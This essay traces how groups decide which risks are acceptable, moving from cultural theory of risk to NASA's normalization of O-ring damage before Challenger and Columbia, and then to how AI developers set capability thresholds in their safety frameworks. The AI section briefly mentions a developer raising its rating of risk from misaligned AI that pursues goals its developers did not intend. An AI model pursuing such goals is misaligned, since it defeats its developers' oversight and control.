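# The social construction of acceptable risk and AI developers' risk judgments

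## How groups select the dangers they fear

The social construction of risk is the process by which a group's shared interpretation determines what counts as a danger and how much of it the group will tolerate. The term does not imply that the danger is unreal. Sociologists and anthropologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by studying disputes over pollution, nuclear power and accidents, and two books contain much of this work. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky asked how people decide which risks to take and which to ignore. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan asked how NASA's engineers came to accept a known flaw in the space shuttle. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face a version of both questions, since they largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept.

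A risk is a possible harm, usually described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word for chances that people can calculate and called the rest uncertainty. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, points out that the more serious public disputes involve a great deal of uncertainty, partly because parts of a complex system can fail together in ways nobody can predict.

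Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken all their planned precautions. Acceptable risk is a level of danger that a group treats as low enough to go ahead, given the alternatives it considers. Judging how large a risk is differs from deciding whether to accept it. *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) reports a survey of the French public in which more people rated the risks of road accidents, smoking and alcohol as high than called for urgent new safety measures against them.

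### The technical approach

Risk analysts tend to date their profession to 1969, when Chauncey Starr published "Social benefits versus technological risk" in Science. Starr argued that if people have lived for years with a certain level of danger from an industry, that level indicates what they find acceptable, and a new technology that is no more dangerous should be accepted too. The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing the field for The New York Review of Books in 1982, pointed out that this method assumes society has already arrived at a satisfactory attitude to risk. He also recalled a US government film that used the method as propaganda for nuclear testing. In the film, a man slips on a bar of soap in the shower, and viewers are meant to conclude that fallout is one more ordinary hazard. But strontium-90 in milk, unlike showering, is not a risk people choose, and adding a new risk is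 not obviously the same as keeping an old one.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of settling such questions in "Acceptable Risk" (1981). One is professional judgment: hire the best technical specialists and let them decide. Another is past tolerance, as in Starr. The last is decision analysis, which comes from economics. The analyst lists the options and the possible consequences of each, multiplies the probability of every consequence by its value, and adds up the results:

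expected value of an option = Σ (probability of each consequence × value of that consequence)

The option with the highest total wins. Hacking thought the authors preferred this approach, though he said they were candid about its problems, including how hard it is to separate facts from values and to detect the analysts' own hidden purposes.

Under the formula, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A plant design that scores 10 wins if the only alternative scores 8, but loses if an engineer then proposes a safer version that scores 12, even though the first design is no more dangerous than before. Fischhoff and colleagues used "acceptable-risk" only as an adjective, to describe a kind of decision problem, because they feared the noun would "connote absolute rather than contingent acceptability."

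Hacking suspected that the change of grammar would encourage people to look for a quick decision that left everybody content instead of the right one. He noticed that the authors counted a shorter wait to restart a nuclear facility among the possible benefits of further research. His worry about the profession seems fair, but it seems less fair as an objection to the word "acceptable", since whether a risk is acceptable does depend on the alternatives. Talking about "acceptability" is harmless as long as people remember that. The harder problem is that somebody has to decide which options and consequences to consider, and they can't do that by calculation.

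### From many dangers to a few

Douglas, an anthropologist, and Wildavsky, a political scientist, started from the problem that most people cannot be aware of most dangers most of the time. Nobody can therefore calculate the total risk they face, but Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that people must act as if they could. People have to attend to some dangers and neglect others. Public alarm does not generally track the biggest threats to life and health, so people are not choosing only by how large the dangers are.

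Their African example, as Hacking retells it, is a people in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These people suffer from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but single out three troubles to worry about and act against: barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. All three are real, but lightning probably doesn't hurt more people there than fever does, and leprosy is hard to overlook. So neither the reality of a danger nor its frequency explains the choice.

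Douglas explains this selection in terms of blame. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by the law professor Dan Kahan, collects passages in which she argues that a belief in danger helps a community brand its wrongdoers. If breaking a rule puts innocent neighbors at risk, everyone has a reason to enforce the rule. People therefore give more attention to a danger they can blame on misconduct than to an equally deadly one they can't. If she is right, people in Zaire should trace the three troubles there to somebody's fault, but the list alone doesn't show whether they do.

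The Hima, a cattle-herding people in Uganda, hold a belief about danger that helps separate them from the farmers they live among, who compete with them for land. A Hima who eats vegetables must fast for twelve hours and undergo a purge before drinking milk, because the Hima believe their cows will suffer otherwise. The rule makes it awkward for a herder to live like a farmer, and the fear of contamination also means that no farmer can keep a cow.

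Douglas and Wildavsky then applied the argument to the United States. They called the public and private institutions that hold power the center, and the voluntary protest groups that oppose them the border. Members of a voluntary group can walk away, which is mostly not a problem for a company or an army. A shared conviction that they are good people facing a corrupt world outside helps keep them in the group, and for that purpose, in a phrase Hacking quotes from the book, "global, irreversible damage serves well." Keeping such a danger in public view therefore also helps hold the group together. The center expects the future to resemble the past and responds to alarm by comparing costs and benefits. Hacking thought the new profession of risk assessor existed to help the center in that debate.

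### Group and grid

Douglas classified groups along two dimensions to predict which dangers each would fear. "Group" is how much of a person's life membership absorbs. People in a strong group depend on one another across many activities, while people in a weak one fend for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age, office or family fixes what a person may do. Combining strong or weak group with strong or weak grid gives four ways of life.

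| Way of life | Group | Grid | Dangers its members should stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | strong | high | crime, disorder, foreign enemies, loss of respect for authority |
| Egalitarian sect | strong | low | industrial pollution, lasting harm to nature |
| Market individualism | weak | low | limits on trade and enterprise |
| Fatalism | weak | high | nothing in particular, since precautions look futile |

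The table is based on the idea that people believe in a danger when recognizing it would help their side. A warning about industrial pollution justifies restrictions on commerce, which egalitarians tend to welcome and individualists tend to resent. People in a hierarchy hear the same warning as an accusation that those in authority are incompetent.

The theory's most vivid American example is the split in the Sierra Club, an old conservation society. The club had grown quickly under an energetic leader, and longstanding members feared that growth would change its character. They outvoted him, and he left to found Friends of the Earth, an officially egalitarian group that fought pollution while the Sierra Club continued to focus on hiking and wilderness. The split fits the theory well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who already cared about pollution left to start a group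 that would fight it, and one case cannot show which explanation is right.

### Hacking's objections

Hacking admired the book but disbelieved a good part of it. He called it a rich collection of anecdotes attached to a "scanty and ill-tested theoretical map." His first objection was that some pollution is real. Cows do not generally get sick because a herder has eaten vegetables, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease, and Douglas and Wildavsky did not emphasize this difference. New technologies also create dangers that did not exist before. Hacking pointed to a liquefied gas plant on an island in the Thames, where a 1978 British government report had estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single accident killing more than 1,500 people. He thought people's fear of such a risk needed no sociological explanation.

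The example may help his opponents more than he intended. One chance in a thousand each year comes to nearly 5 percent over fifty years. That figure shows there is a danger, but people could still disagree about whether to live with it. Some would find it intolerable, and others would accept it for the sake of a gas supply.

Hacking also objected to the book's politics. Douglas and Wildavsky close by admitting a bias towards the center and recommending adaptable central institutions that can cope with surprises. Hacking replied that this does not follow at all from their analysis. He argued that one could equally conclude that a world of fast-changing technology needs an endless supply of border groups to make everyone notice new dangers in time. He was right, and I think most readers would agree. His point also applies outside environmentalism, since an explanation of why a group raises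 an alarm is not evidence that the alarm is false.

### Survey tests

In most tests of the theory, researchers check whether people's worldviews predict how they rate hazards. They report the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in people's answers a statistical model accounts for. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4 percent of the variance.

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, ran the first tests around 1990. Using two surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents, he built scales for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism from questions the surveys happened to contain, and correlated them with how seriously people took 36 social problems. The results looked promising, but Sjöberg (1998) complained in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* that Dake reported only the statistically significant correlations, and that many of the 36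 problems were matters like inflation or strikes. Three of the eight egalitarian statements that Kahan lists, on racial injustice, US interference abroad and the misuse of expert knowledge, also match items among the 36 problems almost word for word. Unless Dake removed them, he was partly correlating nearly identical questions with each other.

Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, gave Dake's scales to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California, and also asked them to rate 51 technological and environmental risks. He found the same pattern of correlations as Dake in a rather different sample, which gives the pattern some support, but the correlations were weak. On average, the scales explained 9.3 percent of the variance in the social concerns and 3.4 percent in the risk ratings. Earlier studies, mainly European, had found about 5 percent, which would rise only to 7 percent after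 correcting for the unreliability of the scales. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong."

His own best model is also somewhat suspect. It explained 48 percent of the variance in risk ratings, but one of its predictors was each person's average rating of all the other risks. People who rate most hazards highly will tend to rate another one highly too, and this tendency does not explain why they are worried.

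The French survey had a much better sample. In 1993, interviewers questioned a representative sample of 1,022 people about 20 hazards. Brenot and colleagues found that worldviews explained at most 6.3 percent of the variance. The strongest correlation, between hierarchy and fear of terrorism, was 0.20. The directions of the correlations mostly matched the theory, with egalitarians more worried about the chemical and nuclear industries and hierarchists about crime, but individualism predicted almost nothing. When interviewers asked specifically about residual risk, worldviews mattered for only four of the 20.

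These numbers are small, but the main rival theory also explains little. The psychometric approach attributes fear to general properties of the hazard itself, and Sjöberg's *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) estimates that it explains about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk.

Defenders of the theory have faulted the surveys. Douglas thought questionnaires could not uncover the underlying assumptions that mattered and, as Short reports, called for ethnographies of what people say and do before and after disasters. Brenot and colleagues likewise held that they had tested Dake's instrument rather than the theory. The anthropologist Steve Rayner went further, arguing that worldviews belong to institutions and that individuals "flit like butterflies from context to context," taking on the outlook of whichever setting they are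 in. If so, a survey of individuals at home is a weak test of the theory. Kahan answers that researchers could check this by moving people at random between settings and seeing whether their fears changed, but that to his knowledge nobody had tried. If Rayner is right, the surveys do not count against the theory, but it remains untested until somebody runs such an experiment.

Kahan preferred to build better scales. Under Dake's method, a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no prediction about such a person. Kahan's approach, cultural cognition, uses one continuous scale for group and one for grid. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) tested it in a telephone survey of 1,844 US adults. Adding worldviews to a model that already contained sex, race, income, education and politics raised the explained variance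 from 21 to 27 percent for environmental risks, from 27 to 40 percent for guns, and from 18 to 21 percent for the health risks of abortion. The paper describes the six-point gain for environmental risks as an increase of nearly 30 percent in explanatory power, which is correct in relative terms. The larger gain for guns is harder to interpret because the measure of gun risk included questions about gun control itself.

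The abortion result is small but more telling. Hierarchists, who worried least about the environment and guns, worried most that abortion endangers women's health, a reversal that a generally anxious temperament could not produce. An experiment that Kahan describes supports the same conclusion. About 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology, gave their view of it either with or without balanced information. Without the information, people of opposed worldviews felt much the same, and the statistical model estimated that 61 percent expected more benefit than risk. With the information, the estimate was 86 percent among hierarchical individualists and 23 percent among egalitarian communitarians.

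Kahan argues that people unknowingly adjust their beliefs to match their peers' because they depend on those peers for esteem. This explanation also answers a longstanding criticism of Douglas and Wildavsky, that they explained beliefs by what a group needs, as if groups could want things.

The link between ideology and perceived risk may be easier to find in organized groups than in the general public. Sjöberg cites a study by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter in which two measures of ideology explained more than 40 percent of the variance in perceived nuclear risk among elites ranging from military to media leaders. He suspected that their measure of risk was too closely tied to politics, and the same ideology scales predicted perceived risk poorly in his Fresno sample. But "Risk and Culture" was about activists and institutions in conflict, and few people in a random sample are activists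 or members of those institutions.

### A strong claim and a moderate one

The term "social construction" is used for two different claims. The strong claim is that risk is only a construct, so a group cannot be right or wrong about it. Douglas and Wildavsky titled their conclusion "Risk is a Collective Construct," and Hacking thought they sometimes came close to the fallacy that everything people perceive is a cultural artifact. None of the evidence above supports the strong claim, and polluted air damages lungs whatever anyone believes about it.

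The moderate claim is that dangers are real, but social processes determine which ones get attention and how much of each people will tolerate. This claim has much better support, some of it from Hacking's own history. London's last great fog came in 1962, and a ban on smoky fuel ended such fogs without any mass movement. Widespread agitation about pollution in America began around 1965, when, according to Hacking, pollution was often less bad than before.

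People seem to settle how much danger they will tolerate in a similar way. In 1981 an electrical fire spread toxic soot through a state office building in Binghamton, New York. Lee Clarke, whose study Short reviews, found that more than twenty organizations negotiated at length over authority and acceptable levels of contamination before they used formal risk assessment, which then helped make their actions look reasonable. Sheila Jasanoff, whose work Short also reviews, found that Western democracies classify and regulate cancer-causing chemicals differently, though the chemistry is the same.

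Groups select dangers partly through the words they use to describe them. Wildavsky told the interviewer Michael Phillips, in *Aaron Wildavsky*, that people once took many risks as part of the job and now increasingly describe them as imposed. He said that "the classification is the decision" if calling a risk involuntary amounts to calling it unacceptable.

The weak survey results barely weaken the moderate claim. They show that a person's general worldview poorly predicts how large that person thinks a given hazard is. Brenot and colleagues noticed that the same scales better predicted which policies people wanted, and whether a risk is acceptable is a judgment about what to do. The moderate claim is also consistent with a group agreeing, carefully and in good faith, that a risk is acceptable and being wrong about the danger, as the NASA engineers in Vaughan's study were.

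## How NASA's engineers came to accept a known flaw

The space shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, each a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases. The second ring was a backup for the first, and engineers counted on a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from both. On January 28, 1986, one of these joints failed to seal. Hot gas burned through it, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

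NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. A presidential commission found that on the night before the launch, managers decided to go ahead over the objections of engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters. Most people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had broken rules and knowingly taken a risk.

### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls starting from the same belief. She was studying organizational misconduct and wanted a case that did not involve a for-profit business. Her sources included over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees never testified before the commission.

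To test her hypothesis, Vaughan examined the three most controversial rule violations. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that the actions had complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, a formal status for serious safety problems, because its members thought this meant he had ignored it. Vaughan explains that at NASA a constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review.

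She dropped the hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in order, starting in 1977. From this she developed her theory of the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group redefines a departure from its original standard as normal and acceptable. The people who made the decisions had seen them as ordinary good practice, though they looked deviant to outsiders after the accident.

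Her claim that nobody violated any rules seems too strong. *An Accident Rooted in History*, the chapter on the joint in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, notes that NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and that the level above apparently never learned of this one. Five days before the accident, staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, also recorded the O-ring problem as closed, which their managers later called an error. Brian Russell of Thiokol had asked for the closure although the problem was unsolved. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." These events don't show a conspiracy, but they do show that people weren't following the rules carefully.

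### How a risk became official

Shortly before the first shuttle flight in 1981, NASA safety staff wrote a document called "The Acceptable Risk Process." They acknowledged that the shuttle was experimental and that some residual risk was unavoidable. Before each launch, engineers had to decide whether that risk was acceptable. The commission was startled to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, the only charts it had looked at. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle.

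Engineers also kept a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. For each part they wrote a "rationale for retention," an argument for continuing to use it. In 1980 they listed the booster joint as critical but redundant, because the second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed. Tests then convinced Marshall that pressure bent the joint open soon after ignition, so the second ring might not seal. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying the joint as redundant. NASA required a backup for the joint, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next flight.

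The Presidential Commission found that this reclassification barely changed what people believed. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still assumed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases. Even the new rationale for retention included a measurement suggesting that it would.

The last procedure was the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings before each launch. Engineers presented their risk assessments at the lowest of four levels, and managers carried the conclusions up to NASA headquarters.

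### Five steps, repeated

Vaughan found the same five steps in flight after flight. Engineers saw a signal of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. After flight 41-B in February 1984, for example, engineers took the boosters apart and found a charred patch up to 0.050 inches deep on an O-ring. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the damage. Thiokol's analysts calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Headquarters then approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion," and it launched in April.

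The original design allowed for no erosion at all. The commission's records show how far the accepted level moved from there.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why managers kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a first ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty; the next headquarters review did not discuss the damage |
| 41-B, February 1984 | up to 0.050 inches on a first ring | calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, against a tested limit of 0.095 |
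| 51-C, January 1985 | soot past the first ring and heat damage to the second | "limited exposure and redundancy," citing the review that followed 41-B |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches on a first ring that never sealed, and 0.032 on the second | Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak test and raised its pressure |

The entry for 51-C shows that managers used their acceptance of an older kind of damage as a precedent for accepting a new kind. They also relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

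The damage on 51-B was almost twice the calculated maximum. It occurred where the booster meets its nozzle, a different joint from the one whose failure later destroyed Challenger. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the calculation had assumed the ring would seal, but this one had not. He imposed the launch constraint and then waived it for each of the six remaining flights before the accident. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other.

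Both organizations knew the remedy had a drawback. Engineers tested each joint for leaks by forcing air into it, which could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the ring. As they raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. They accepted more frequent damage so they could be more confident that the ring was in place.

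The safety margin depended on which figures people compared. Mulloy told the commission that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches missing, while the worst erosion on a joint between cases, the type that later failed on Challenger, had been 0.053 inches. That gave a margin of about two and a half to one. A questioner reminded him that earlier reviews had compared a predicted 0.090 inches with a tested 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent.

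### Why the acceptance lasted

Vaughan gives three causes. The first is the production of culture, in which repeated decisions create a shared belief that a risk is acceptable. The first acceptance of the flaw gave the work group (the managers and engineers closest to the joints) a numerical standard, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Vaughan calls this process "an incremental descent into poor judgment." She was surprised to find that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the analyses used to justify accepting the flaw earlier.

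She argues that the commission divided the work group too neatly into good engineers and bad managers. She is largely right, though she plays down some of the warnings. She points out that in 1977 the NASA engineer Leon Ray called making "no change" to the joint's design unacceptable, not the design itself. But in a memo he drafted two years later, Ray called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable." She also says that when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" in 1985, he was using an official failure category that covered more than 700 parts. But in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine use of an official term.

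The second cause is the culture of production, the professional and organizational setting in which people routinely trade safety against cost and schedule. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget from the start. NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol fourth for design and development, but NASA chose the company mainly because it was cheap. Engineers learn to work within such limits. One manager told Vaughan he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

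The third cause is structural secrecy, in which division of labor and hierarchy hide the seriousness of a problem without anyone intending to. Some of this secrecy came from the order in which information arrived. Warning signals were mixed when several undamaged flights followed an attempted fix, and weak when the damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, the signals became routine and people paid less attention to them.

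The reviews also removed detail. Issues that were argued over for a day at the lowest level got two pages and ten minutes at the top. After 51-C, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis warning that cold made gas more likely to get past a ring. Headquarters received only a single chart that did not mention temperature. NASA's safety staff could not easily correct this, because they depended on the same engineers for information.

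The commission's evidence contradicts Vaughan's claim that "everyone knew" about the recurring damage and that people differed only in how they understood the risk. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about." NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup. Structural secrecy seems to have hidden the problem itself from some people, as well as its seriousness.

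### The night before the launch

The forecast for January 28 was unusually cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F and that the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The engineers took their limit from 51-C, the coldest earlier flight, which had returned with soot behind its O-rings, so even the people who objected were using the worst condition a flight had survived as their standard.

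The engineers had data for a much stronger argument than the one they made. The Presidential Commission found that managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, where no pattern was visible. When investigators added the undamaged flights, they found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators drew the line between warm and cold afterwards.

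Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference from interviews with all 34 participants and found the same three causes. Less than a year earlier, Thiokol had concluded that a flight could repeat the damage seen on 51-C and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable." Its engineers now had to persuade managers to reverse a position the engineers had helped establish. The participants were also in three locations, and those at each knew little about what was happening at the other two. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and NASA's managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute. One engineer later told investigators, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything," to explain not doing more to stop the launch.

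### Feynman's odds

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed, and he rejected the claim that this gave the joint a safety factor of three. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the design has already failed and there is no safety factor.

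Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. His own estimate was around 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the program's twenty-fifth flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 0.025 percent if the managers' figure is right.

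Vaughan answers that nobody was playing roulette, because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the managers were knowingly gambling. But Feynman also thought that officials had "fooled themselves," and his main objection was to the analysis. The erosion model was a curve fitted to scattered data, and he noted that actual erosion could easily be twice the prediction. The calculated maximum was 0.090 inches, and 51-B had come back with nearly twice that, 0.171 inches. Vaughan's reply does not answer this objection, because people's sincere belief in the model did not make it more accurate.

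The gap between the estimates also complicates Vaughan's account of agreement between managers and engineers. They could agree that a flight should go ahead and still have vastly different views of how dangerous it was.

### Choice and responsibility

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) argues that calling the launch a "mistake" excuses the people who chose it. He quotes her finding that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system" and asks how that can be part of a banal error. A reasonable answer is that the officials and the work group were different people. "Mistake" is a fair word for what the work group did under conditions it had not chosen, but it fits the officials who cut safety staff and testing much less well.

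Allinson is most persuasive when he asks to whom the risk was acceptable, since nobody had told the astronauts about the O-ring problem. Vaughan explains how NASA's engineers came to accept the risk, but they could not consent to it for the crew. Explaining why the process left the astronauts out does not answer Allinson's objection.

Allinson also argues that managers had the burden of proof backwards. He says nobody can prove that a launch is certain to fail, and the people who wanted to fly should have had to show that it was safe. According to him, Vaughan says the burden shifted because Thiokol had departed from its usual position. That is a plausible description of what happened, since flying had become the default after years of official acceptance, and an objector had to justify the change. But Allinson is right that this was a bad rule for a decision about seven lives.

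He is less reliable on the teleconference. He says nearly twenty engineers unanimously opposed the launch. Vaughan counted fifteen working engineers, of whom seven opposed it, and reports that the commission called only those seven to testify. Her count is probably more accurate because it is based on interviews with everyone involved.

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Most offered only minor factual corrections, but Boisjoly, who had fought hardest against the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson makes the same complaint at length and quotes her claim about the teleconference that "it is unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise."

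Feynman's appendix offers some support for Boisjoly. Feynman found the same slackening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, where engineers eventually certified turbine blades for a running time at which they had already found cracks. But he did not find it among the people who checked the flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and its members treated any error they found as very serious. They worked for the same agency under much the same pressure to economize. The culture of production therefore made drift likely, but a group could prevent it by the way it organized its checking.

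Vaughan later wrote in *System Effects* that structure strongly influences what people do but does not fully determine it. This more moderate position is easier to defend than the passage Allinson quotes, and it does not weaken Vaughan's account of the five steps.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that a piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's left wing during launch, and that hot gas entered through the damage. Foam had struck the shuttle on every earlier mission, and NASA had repeatedly defined this as an acceptable risk. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle program manager said after the accident. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for satellite images of the wing, but managers refused the request.

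At the end of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident because she expected new people in the same positions to face the same pressures. After the Challenger accident, the managers responsible for the launch moved to other jobs or retired early, so Columbia is good evidence that replacing them was not enough. NASA also set up a new safety office, but did not give it the direct authority the commission had asked for, and budget cuts later reduced its staff.

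The board that investigated the Columbia accident largely adopted Vaughan's explanation, but its agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because she worked on its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The record of the foam strikes and the refused requests for images does not depend on her interpretation. The board also found that an informal chain of command had operated outside NASA's rules, so people following procedure does not fully explain the Columbia accident.

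Both cases are disasters, so it is hard to say how often accepting an anomaly ends badly. Vaughan notes that every mission returned with unexpected problems in many parts, and most of those problems never destroyed a shuttle. Engineers who revise a standard because they have learned something go through the same five steps as engineers who are drifting. One way to tell the difference is to compare each new result with the original standard as well as with the last flight. NASA's original standard for the O-rings was no erosion, and the shuttle failed to meet it on its second flight.

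## How AI developers set and revise the risk they accept

NASA had an original standard for its O-rings, so anyone could compare later flights with it. The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own standards and can rewrite them. They publish these standards as safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which model capabilities or risks require safeguards or a halt. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

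### From a judgment to a procedure

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. A company chooses a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must add safeguards. Its staff test new models against the threshold. If a model has reached it or might have, they add the safeguards, and a senior leader decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The company then publishes its reasoning.

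OpenAI went through these steps with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. Two days later, it released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching the highest threshold therefore changed the safeguards OpenAI needed but did not keep Astra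 off the market for long.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no threshold "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk." Google may therefore never have to decide whether a danger without a threshold is acceptable. It has a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its main framework in April 2025, but harmful manipulation is one of four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Two companies with similar technology had selected different dangers, much as Douglas and Wildavsky would expect, and then outside rules made their lists more similar.

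### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators in the US and Europe require airliner manufacturers to show that any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a condition at that limit would cause a crash about once every 20 years. In 1986, US nuclear regulators set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people near the plant already face. This is close to Starr's method of judging a new danger by the ones people already live with. In both industries, a government sets the level and companies have to show that they meet it.

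OpenAI's Critical threshold has no such figure. It describes what a model can do, but not how likely a disaster is or how many people it would hurt. The companies have a reasonable defense, since nobody has decades of AI accident records to calculate from, while staff can at least test a model's abilities. A number also doesn't guarantee sound judgment, as the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 showed.

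Without a limit on harm, outsiders can't tell how much risk a company is willing to take. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low." Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its automated filters that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting both, but nobody outside the company can say whether "low" is close to the most risk it would accept.

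The EU's code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes partway towards requiring a risk threshold. For each systemic risk, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. But the tiers have to describe capabilities, and estimates of risk are optional. The company also decides where to set the tiers, whereas aviation regulators set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

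### Who decides

Anthropic uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google uses a framework that also covers Google DeepMind. Under each framework, people inside the company make the final decision.

| Company | Deciding words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
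| OpenAI | safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | whether the residual risk is "acceptable" | "the appropriate governance function" |

None of these phrases settles a hard case. Google's is circular because staff accept a risk once they judge that safeguards have reduced it to "an acceptable level." Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis," and it does not identify the governance function.

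Google lists what its staff should consider, including what rival models can do. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. This argument is legitimate because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives, but it becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Each can treat the others' weak safeguards as a reason to accept a little more risk, and the total risk can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

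Anthropic has some protection against this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks rivals already pose. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the comparison with rivals.

### Learning or normalization

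Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to these companies. They compare AI development with the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find four mechanisms at work in it:

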